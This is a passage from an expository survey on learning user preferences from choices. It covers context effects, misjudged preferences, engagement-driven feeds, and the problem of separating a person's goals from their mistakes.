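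When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student broke the inequalities significantly, on both sets of cash gambles. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting about 77 per cent of simulated violations.

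They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. This is good support for the idea that people have a coherent ranking each time they choose, but weaker support for the reasonable user assumption, which also requires the ranking to stay the same from one choice to the next.

Ranyard and colleagues went back to Tversky's experiment and four replications, including this one, to find out which model best explained each person's choices. In their main model, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. If two gambles are n steps apart in the table, the probability of taking the larger prize is

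P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁n)))

For the participant described above, the best fit has a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. These values give an 82 per cent chance of choosing the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and a 20 per cent chance of choosing a over e, so two parameters are enough to reproduce the circle.

Three of the five studies tested all their participants instead of selecting those who seemed likely to be intransitive. In those three, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity for 31 of 77 people, or 40 per cent. The share was lowest, at 4 of 18, in Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment. Researchers still disagree about these replications, and *Risky decision making* (2016) counts that experiment among several that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

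Tversky designed the gambles to produce circular choices, so the 40 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary decisions. But the result shows that a simple rule for comparing options can make a large minority of people unreasonable, even when they see only two options at a time.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that give people a better reason to choose in a circle. To illustrate, suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always takes the lottery that will probably pay more therefore chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In the experiment, such circles could be the most common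 pattern. People's choices also changed systematically when the set of available lotteries grew or shrank.

### Adding a worse option

The best-known change of this kind is the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when people also see a similar but clearly worse one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) described it as a violation of regularity, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular.

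In an invented example, hotel A has better reviews and hotel B is cheaper. Hotel D, the decoy, has the same reviews as B but costs more, so B dominates it.

| Hotels shown | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| A, B and D | 38% | 57% | 5% |

The traveller's choice from the pair implies that A is worth more than B, but their choice from the larger set implies the opposite, so no fixed utility function makes both choices reasonable.

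A weaker attraction effect needn't violate the assumption. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) imagine that 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London, both with free coffee. When they add a decoy, a London trip without coffee, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent. Paris could still be the most popular choice, with up to 60 per cent, although they call this a preference reversal.

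The learner can still gain even when the order changes. Suppose hotels A, B and D are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The traveller picks B too often from the larger set, but she almost never picks D, and the expected gain is 0.495 points per round, compared with 0.2 for the pair. As long as A is the best hotel and D the worst, the gain from her choices in this set can't be negative, because she picks A and B each more than a third of the time and D less than a third.

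Even so, if the program has a separate weight for each hotel and keeps showing her all three, it raises B's weight by 0.355 per round on average and A's by only 0.07. It ends up recommending B, which is worth 1 point less to her than A. Showing her only A and B would avoid this.

How often this happens depends on the options people see. De Peuter and colleagues note that context effects may not appear when a program asks about preferences. But they cite evidence of them in people's choices between gambles and between products, in people's judgments about what they see, and in the choices of jays and honeybees. The attraction effect also appears in the choices of a single person, so differences between people can't fully explain it.

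### The same hotel listed twice

An option can also lose its place in the order when the set contains a copy of it. Suppose a traveller is choosing between hotel A, worth 2 points to her on average, and hotel B, worth 1, and she picks A 60 per cent of the time. The site then also lists A under another seller's name. She still picks that hotel 60 per cent of the time, but splits those picks equally between the two listings, A and A′. Each listing now gets 30 per cent of her picks, while B gets 40 per cent.

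| Hotels shown | A | A′ | B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | – | 40% | +0.2 |
| A, A′ and B | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

B is now the listing she is most likely to pick, although it is the worst option. A random pick from the three listings would average 1.67 points, while hers still averages 1.6. With n listings of A, the expected gain is 0.6/n − 0.4, so each further copy lowers it. Hotels that are only similar to A can cause the same problem by splitting its share of her picks.

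This can happen even if the traveller makes no mistakes. Suppose 60 per cent of her trips are for work, when A is worth 3 points to her and B nothing, and the rest are with her family, when A is worth 0.5 and B 2.5. On average, A is worth 2 points and B 1. She picks the better hotel on every trip, but the learner still moves in the wrong direction on average because it has no data on which kind of trip she is taking. If it recorded each trip's purpose as context, her choices would count as perfect. Removing duplicates or showing only pairs would also prevent the negative gain.

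Dragone and colleagues' experiments couldn't have revealed this problem because their simulated users followed the Plackett–Luce formula, which keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities the same in every set. If a user picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, then under this formula listing A twice would give each listing 37.5 per cent of the picks and B 25 per cent, raising A's total to 75 per cent. The formula also rules out the attraction effect.

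### Can a sensible person be swayed by a decoy?

Andrew Howes and co-authors (2016) disagreed with the many researchers who have taken context effects as evidence that people don't choose what is best for them. In their model, which De Peuter and colleagues build on, a person has a fixed utility function but perceives the options imperfectly. She gets a rough impression of each option's overall utility and compares the options one attribute at a time, sometimes misjudging which is better or whether they are about the same. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility given everything she has noticed.

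A decoy can affect her choice because it gives her information. In a simplified case, suppose hotels' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the traveller can't tell at all how good A and B are overall, so she expects each to have a utility of 0.5. Then she sees that B matches the decoy, D, on reviews and is cheaper. B is therefore better than D, and the better of two hotels has a utility of 0.67 on average. A has better reviews than D but costs more, so she learns little about A from that comparison. It therefore makes sense for her to pick B.

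If A is the better hotel, the same reasoning leads her to the worse one whenever the decoy appears, so she is still not a reasonable user on that set. But if her expectations about hotels are accurate, she does at least as well as a random pick on average over all the sets she meets, so the Choice Perceptron's expected gain, averaged over those sets, is at least zero. This is weaker than the original result, which holds for every set. The difference matters because a program that selects its own questions may show her the misleading sets more often than she would otherwise meet them.

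*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) also treats context effects as sensible, but explains them by what people have learned from past choices, without assuming a utility function.

### Learning preferences with a model of perception

De Peuter and colleagues turned Howes's model into a method for learning preferences. The learner sees the options and the choice but not what the person noticed, so it has to average over everything she might have noticed. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so they trained one neural network to estimate the expected utilities a person would infer from what she noticed, and another to predict her choice probabilities. They call the result CRCS, for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate.

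They compared it with the Bradley–Terry model (in its form for larger sets) and with the earlier Linear Context Logit (LCL), in which each feature's weight depends on the average features of the options shown. They also built a combination, LC-CRCS. All the methods used a linear utility function. The scores below measure how badly each method predicted choices not used to fit it, so lower is better.

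| What people chose | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three hotels, by price and rating | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| One of six alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| The best value of three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS was significantly better than both older methods on all the datasets except the cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train the networks properly.

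The improvements are small, though. In the hotel data, Bradley–Terry typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 39 per cent, and LC-CRCS gave it 41 per cent. In the property data, the figures were 53 and 55 per cent. The researchers who collected these data designed the sets of options to produce context effects, so the advantage might be even smaller for options not chosen for that purpose.

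The model of perception is more useful when the learner has few answers. De Peuter and colleagues replayed the recorded answers of 75 people from the property study, letting each method select 25 questions per person. From the first answer on, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the other methods. LCL can learn some of the same effects, but it needs much more data.

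CRCS also recommended good designs for car crash structures and drainage networks after about 10 questions. But the simulated designers who answered the questions followed CRCS, so this shows only that the method works when its model of the user is right.

A method can predict choices better without having found the right utilities. In the voting-district study, small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts, so De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with the ones implied by each method's estimated utilities. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite, CRCS scored 0.62, LC-CRCS 0.53, LCL 0.29 and Bradley–Terry 0.16.

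To get these results, De Peuter and colleagues had to restrict how much of people's behaviour LCL, CRCS and LC-CRCS could attribute to context, and they tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings used in the comparison. Without the restrictions, the three methods scored −0.36, −0.17 and −0.04, all worse than Bradley–Terry. The researchers suspect that the participants had different ideas of what makes a district compact, and that the methods wrongly attributed some of these differences to context.

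## What happens when people misjudge their own preferences?

A program can avoid decoys and duplicates by changing which options it shows, but this doesn't help when a person misjudges what she likes, because she makes the same error with every query set.

Suppose a viewer is choosing films on a streaming service, and each film has two features, excitement and substance. Her true weights are (1, 2), so substance counts twice as much as excitement toward how good a film is for her. But she chooses late in the evening, after watching trailers, when she judges films with the weights (3, 1). Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with λ = 1, applied to her judged utility instead of her true utility.

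| Film | Excitement | Substance | True utility | Judged utility | Chance that she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Documentary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 |

If a user picks the worse of two films 88 per cent of the time, the gain formula for pairs gives an expected utility gain of (2 × 0.12 − 1) × 1 = −0.76. Because the gain is negative, the Choice Perceptron moves away from her true weights on average.

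She does better on other pairs. If one film is both more exciting and more substantial, it has higher utility under either set of weights. Suppose the films in each pair are as far apart as the thriller and the documentary, but the pairs differ in every direction equally often. If we draw the two sets of weights as arrows, the cosine of the angle between them is (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(√5 × √10) = 0.71, so the angle is 45 degrees. True and judged utility therefore rank the films differently in 45/180 of the pairs, or one in four. The expected gain over all pairs is +1.29 per round. A viewer who judged films by the true weights would produce a gain of 1.63, so by the measure that Dragone and colleagues use, the learner gets about four fifths of the benefit.

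It is still learning the wrong weights. Every pair has a mirror image on the other side of the judged weights, and she answers both equally reliably, so the parts of the two updates perpendicular to the judged weights cancel. The average update is (0.77, 0.26), which points exactly along (3, 1) and has a true utility of 0.77 + 2 × 0.26 = 1.29, as before. The gain is positive only because the judged weights point less than 90 degrees away from the true ones, which means she ranks more than half of all pairs correctly.

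More data makes this worse in one respect, because it increases the program's confidence in its mistaken estimate. After 1,000 rounds with a step size of 1, the estimate is about (771, 257), and chance moves each number by only 20 or 30. A learner that fitted the Bradley–Terry formula would arrive at (3, 1) rather than a multiple of it. Asking about other films wouldn't help either, though it would if the user were reasonable and the program had got her weights wrong by showing her the same few options.

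The loss can be large. Suppose the catalogue has a film for every combination of excitement and substance whose squares add up to 1. The best film for her has 0.45 of excitement and 0.89 of substance and is worth 2.24 points. The program recommends one with 0.95 of excitement and 0.32 of substance, worth 1.58 points, and will keep recommending it. Similarly, persistent slack keeps regret above zero when users make corrections.

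### Are people's mistakes systematic?

The viewer always errs in favour of excitement. Real people's errors might instead be random, which would do little lasting harm, so we need evidence that they consistently lean one way.

Much of the doubt about self-knowledge comes from research on how people predict their feelings. Gilbert and co-authors (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Knowing the other woman's reaction roughly halved the error, although participants expected the profile to be more useful. Only 25 women made these predictions, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result.

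This shows that people predict their feelings badly, but not that they err in one direction. Other studies found that people overestimate how strongly they will react to events. Levine and co-authors (2012) argued that much of this overestimate came from the wording of the questions, because people predicted how they would feel about the event, but researchers later asked them how they felt in general.

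People seem to be better at predicting which films they will like. MovieLens, a site where members rate films, asked members on its homepage to forecast their ratings of films they hadn't seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared 551 of these forecasts, from 277 members, with the ratings the members gave at least a day later. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. When a member later gave two films different ratings, her forecasts had put them in the right order 72 per cent of the time.

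That is well above the one half that reasonableness requires for a pair. But an average can hide errors about particular genres, and the viewer in the example also ranks about three quarters of pairs correctly. Earlier research on MovieLens found that members' forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but opposite errors about thrillers and documentaries could cancel out to give the same result. The sample is also selective, since members later rated only about 2 per cent of the films they had made forecasts about, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Chen and colleagues checked whether the forecast had influenced the rating. For films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen, the correlation was still 0.67.

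There is clearer evidence of a direction when people choose for a future in which they will feel different. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. They asked some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and varied the delivery time in the same way. These are the shares that chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar:

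| When they chose | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

When people choose a snack to eat a week later, it makes sense to choose differently for a hungry afternoon than for the hour after lunch. Their hunger at the time of choosing shouldn't matter, since it will have passed by then, but it raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 22 points for the afternoon and 16 points for after lunch. Economists call this tendency to treat a present state as if it would last "projection bias". A program that always asked for orders just before lunch would get the same error every time.

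The table doesn't show that hunger reversed the order of a typical worker's choices. Most workers chose the same kind of snack in both rows, and a person whose chance of picking the better snack fell from 74 to 58 per cent would still be reasonable. A program would be wrong about the workers whose choice depended on when they were asked.

People also give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. Participants decided once in advance and again on the first date, when they put off more of the work. Effort at any later date counted for an estimated 0.9 times as much as effort that day, so a task due immediately felt about 11 per cent worse than the same task due later.

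Several earlier experiments had not found this pattern when people chose between sums of money on different dates. In the same researchers' companion study with money, the figure was about 0.97, close to no bias. One explanation is that people don't consume money on the day they receive it. The estimate for effort is more relevant to films and snacks, but an 11 per cent distortion reverses a choice only if the options are close in value. That distortion is much smaller than the viewer's error, which triples the weight on excitement and halves the weight on substance.

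### When a longer session is a worse one

Small distortions can add up when a person makes the same choice hundreds of times, as when scrolling through a feed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

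In the model, a user with an impulsive side and a considered side looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, which happens with probability p, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, her considered side decides whether to leave. While her considered side is interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her. For every item she looks at, she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

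The session therefore has two parts. The first lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, she wants to stop but continues for as long as impulse carries her, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't visit. Suppose v̄ is 1.5, W is 1, and the platform tries several kinds of content.

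| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 items | 5 |
| Somewhat harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 items | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 13/14 | 14 items | 7 |

The last two rows look the same to the platform, because both sessions are 14 items long, but one is worth seven times as much to the user. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when they last 15 items and are worth nothing to her. Beyond that, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some heavy users quit abruptly.

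We can also treat each of her decisions as a choice between viewing another item and leaving. In the second part of the session, leaving is the better option, but she views another item with probability p. She is therefore reasonable in this part if p is at most one half, even though she still wastes some time. If p is 0.8, she is not reasonable, and a program that treats each further item she views as evidence that she wants more of the same will draw the wrong conclusion from every session that runs too long.

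Content that is hard to stop watching isn't always bad for the user in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's utility rises from 5 to 6 and sessions get longer. After that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when sessions last nearly 19 items. A platform that had tested only small changes would have good evidence that longer sessions meant happier users, but it would be wrong to extrapolate from that evidence.

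The model shows that a well-meaning platform can still serve its users badly if it assumes that their behaviour reflects what they want. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has measured p and q here. It also assumes that the user can predict how worthwhile a visit will be.

### Do people click on what they say they value?

Several field studies have compared what people do on a platform with what they say they want from it. Neither is the same as true utility, but if they consistently differ in one direction, at least one must be misleading.

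Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user these tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

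Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. As in the viewer's case, learning from behaviour does some good on average but goes wrong on a particular kind of comparison. The political tweets that the algorithm selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, which may be why they attracted attention that users didn't endorse.

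Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 tweets by the users' own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A user's stated wishes may therefore be one-sided too, and someone who thinks people are better off hearing from the other side wouldn't treat those wishes as true utility. The study covers a single platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

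The kind of behaviour matters as well. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of the same platform, now called X, in autumn 2024. They asked how important users found 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to express users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

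The researchers then looked at what users did with the posts in the following 24 hours.

| Behaviour | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it. An algorithm that counts replies as approval will show them more posts they object to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose this as an explanation for the negative correlation, but they haven't tested whether it is the cause. The figures in the table come from only 961 actions by 149 people. A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation between users' values and the algorithm's choices for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

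If a person's likes and reposts usually follow their values but their replies don't, the "reasonable user" assumption may hold for likes and reposts but not for replies. Choosing which behaviour a program learns from therefore gives some control over how well the assumption holds.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) goes further than these comparisons by reporting an experiment that changed what people saw. The 6,488 participants received recommendations that matched either their actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they would like to prefer. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well. Choosing the system with more clicks would therefore have meant choosing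 the one that was worse by the participants' own account. Still, people may say they have spent their time well partly because they approve of the kind of thing they were shown.

Platforms have their own reasons to look beyond clicks. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual items was associated with long-term retention. Not every survey showed this link, and there was no clear public evidence for it. If the finding holds up, people's later decisions to return agree better with some of their survey answers than with their earlier clicks.

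People whose clicks differ from their stated interests haven't always misjudged their preferences, though. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of records from a news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The topics people had selected as interests matched their clicks better than chance, but only partly. Some of the mismatch could come from breaking news, as when someone who selected "science" reads about an earthquake, or from habit or the app's layout. Many clicks also came from headlines, notifications and other places outside the recommendation lists.

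Interviews can help separate these cases, but they don't show how common each one is. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants mostly blamed the feed for putting engagement before quality. The study deliberately excluded people without this gap, so it can't show how common the gap is.

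### People who are still finding out what they like

Some misjudgments come from inexperience. A viewer who has never watched a documentary may wrongly expect to be bored, and she can correct that by watching a few. Her errors shrink as she watches more, but until then they are systematic rather than random.

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a person's estimate of an item becomes reliable only after she has tried similar items, and what she tries depends on what the recommendation program offers and what she picks. If the program offers mostly thrillers at first, she learns about thrillers but not documentaries. When it later offers an excellent documentary, she turns it down, and because she hasn't watched it, she will turn down the next one too. The program records each refusal as evidence that she dislikes documentaries.

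In their model, the program offers two items per round. The user has true weights but doesn't know them. She picks the item that looks better under her current estimate, though she may rate unfamiliar items higher out of curiosity or lower out of caution. She then finds out how good the item was, with some random error, and updates her estimate. The program receives only her choice of item.

The researchers' algorithm keeps a region of weights that she might have, shaped like a stretched ball. It uses her answers about pairs of items to cut away parts of this region. Before each cut, it works out whether she has had enough experience for her answer to be trusted. If she hasn't, it ignores the answer and shows her items of the kind she has tried least, so that her later answers will be better. It also leaves a margin for error with every cut, because a single mistaken cut could permanently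 remove her true weights. Once the region is small enough, the algorithm recommends whatever looks best.

The total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to d² × T^(½ + γ), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The exponent γ, which lies between 0 and ½, measures how slowly the user learns, or how far her curiosity or caution leads her from her estimate. At γ = 0, halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds, the same rate as in the bounds for the Choice Perceptron. At γ = ¼, it takes 16 times as many. As γ approaches ½, the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks, because the program can't converge on the user's preferences if her own estimate of them never converges.

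Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than about √T in general, so their algorithm's rate is close to the best possible for fast learners. They tested it only on synthetic data, and it needs an upper limit on γ to determine when an answer is reliable. It also has to recommend some films that the user may not enjoy.

Their result depends on the user noticing how good each item was after trying it. A viewer who overrates thrillers because she has seen few documentaries would gradually move from (3, 1) towards (1, 2). If she overrates them because she is tired every evening, and is just as tired the next day, more experience may never change her choices. The snack study is discouraging in this respect, since the office workers misjudged their preferences despite having been hungry many times before.

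### Who is to say that a choice was a mistake?

All of this assumes that the viewer's true weights are (1, 2) even though she keeps choosing as if they were (3, 1). A sceptic can reply that her choices are the best evidence of what she wants, and that an observer who calls them mistakes is only substituting his own taste for hers. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because people lose little by misstating their preferences and often tell researchers what they think the researchers would like to hear.

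The sceptic is right that data on choices can't settle the matter alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the considered side's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences; they don't infer this from behaviour. If they assumed the reverse, the long sessions would be the good ones, and the considered side would be interfering with what the person actually wants.

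Bernheim and Rangel (2009) answered the sceptic by still using a person's choices as the standard, but recording the circumstances of each choice as well. These are circumstances, such as the time of day or how someone presents the options, that affect what she picks but not what is good for her. By their criterion, option A is better than option B if she never picks B when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If her choices conflict, the criterion leaves the two options unranked.

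Their criterion needs to be loosened somewhat for noisy choosers, who occasionally pick nearly every option. We could instead require that the person favours the same option in all circumstances. Suppose the viewer uses the weights (3, 1) when she chooses on the night, but (1, 2) when she plans her viewing a week ahead. The two sets of weights agree on three quarters of the pairs, so a program could rank the options in those pairs without choosing between the two sets. It couldn't rank the thriller and the documentary, because the weights disagree about them.

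To rank more pairs, Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard choices if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by cars coming from the right. The visitors didn't notice the traffic, so nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. The evidence has to concern how the person processed the information, so the observer can't discard a choice merely because he disapproves of the result.

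Kőszegi and Rabin argued that choices themselves can reveal mistakes, given a modest assumption about what the person wants. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone chooses a bet that pays $10 if the next toss is tails over one that pays $11 if it is heads. If she wants money and doesn't care how coins land, she must believe that the chance of tails is above 52 per cent, which is false. A sceptic could say that she simply likes betting on tails, but that would be a strange taste, while the mistaken belief is common. Even treating an ordinary choice as a preference requires some assumption of this kind, since a person who picks a thriller might have pressed the wrong button.

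This argument works well for mispredicted feelings. If the viewer picks thrillers because she expects to enjoy them more, but then consistently rates the documentaries higher, she was wrong by her own standard. The MovieLens forecasts are a test of this sort. The argument doesn't help if she knows she will wish she had watched the documentary and picks the thriller anyway. She holds no false belief, but what she wants now conflicts with what she wanted earlier or will want later.

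The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI system learning from a person's behaviour should count something as a bias only if that person agrees that it is one. Many people would call their own procrastination or prejudice a bias. In the experiment with tedious tasks, participants who put off more work were also more likely to want a way to commit themselves to their earlier decisions, which suggests that at least some of them saw the delay as a fault.

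Asking the person also keeps choices that only look irrational from being treated as errors. The essay's example is a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If someone else takes the largest slice first, she will no longer want the second-largest, because it is now the largest one left. An observer who expects consistent choices would call this an error, since her choice depends on options she didn't pick, but she would defend it.

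Her endorsement can also depend on when someone asks for it. The essay points out that an addict may say he wants to go on being an addict, although he would have said the opposite if he had never started. A program that asks the questions can also influence the answers through its wording. The essay suggests relying on behaviour from a period that the program couldn't have affected, such as the year before it arrived. For the viewer, this would mean using the films she watched before she joined the streaming service, but she may have been just as tired in the evenings then.

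## Can a learner detect and correct systematic mistakes?

A learner can't tell from the viewer's picks whether she really values excitement three times as much as substance or misjudges films in the evening, because she would make the same picks either way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives the value to her of each action in each situation, so it serves as true utility for someone who acts over several steps. The planner turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is a policy π, which lists what she does in every situation, and a pair (p, R) fits that policy if p(R) = π.

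The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. More data wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

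Most of these pairs are implausible, but one is harder to dismiss. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do their opposites, a planner that aims for the lowest reward and a reward function with good and bad swapped. The laptop shopper could be a reasonable user who values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1 points, or someone who values them at −3, −2 and −1 and reliably favours the worse option. In the Plackett–Luce formula, each probability depends only on the product λu*, so changing the sign of both λ and u* changes nothing the learner can observe.

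Assuming that the viewer is reasonable rules out the second explanation. The learner needs this assumption because her choices alone don't reveal the direction of her preferences. Data can still refute it if she ranks the same films differently depending on which others are offered, as can happen with decoys and duplicates. But checking for such reversals won't detect a viewer who always judges films by the same wrong weights.

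### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

A learner can't tell which way a person's preferences point by choosing the simplest explanation of her choices. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the explanation in which she pursues her goals is about as long as the one in which she has the opposite goals and reliably acts against them.

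It also favours explanations that nobody would accept. In one, the person has no preferences and simply follows π. In another, she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Both are hardly longer than a description of π, and no explanation that fits can be much shorter, because each contains enough information to work out π. The proof requires a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, since someone could always design a language that makes the right explanation the shortest.

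Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is longer than these, because an accurate account of a person has to say how strong each of her biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, so an account of a person's mistakes contains judgments that aren't in her behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed explanation is still as simple as the correct one.

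Extra assumptions can allow a learner to detect and correct systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think that people must share some of them, since we often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. The assumption that the user is reasonable is one of them. The learner's conclusions are only as good as the assumptions it makes, and the choices it learns from can't confirm those assumptions.

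Evidence about how a person decides can help separate her preferences from her mistakes when her choices alone can't. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. To do this with a real person, we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

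### Doing better than the person

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argues that a program must separate people's goals from their mistakes if it is to make better decisions than they do. A program that only imitates people doesn't need to do this. But a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour reproduces her mistakes too, so improving on her requires a model of her errors to specify which parts of her behaviour to discard.

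In the film example, the weights (3, 1) predict the viewer's picks better than any others, so a program that maximises accuracy will recommend the thriller. It can recommend the documentary only if it has some basis for treating her picks as mistaken, and predicting them more accurately will never provide one.

Christiano's "easy" goal inference problem is to work out what someone wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do in any circumstances. He considers even this unsolved. He accepts that a simple model of error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people depart from rationality is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely.

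That seems too pessimistic for noise. The shopper picks the best laptop on only half her visits, but a program that learns the right order can recommend it every time. This doesn't require a detailed account of her errors, only the knowledge that they don't reverse the order. Correcting a systematic misjudgment, however, requires knowing its direction and approximate size.

### Building in known biases

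A learner can start from a bias that psychologists have described. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value.

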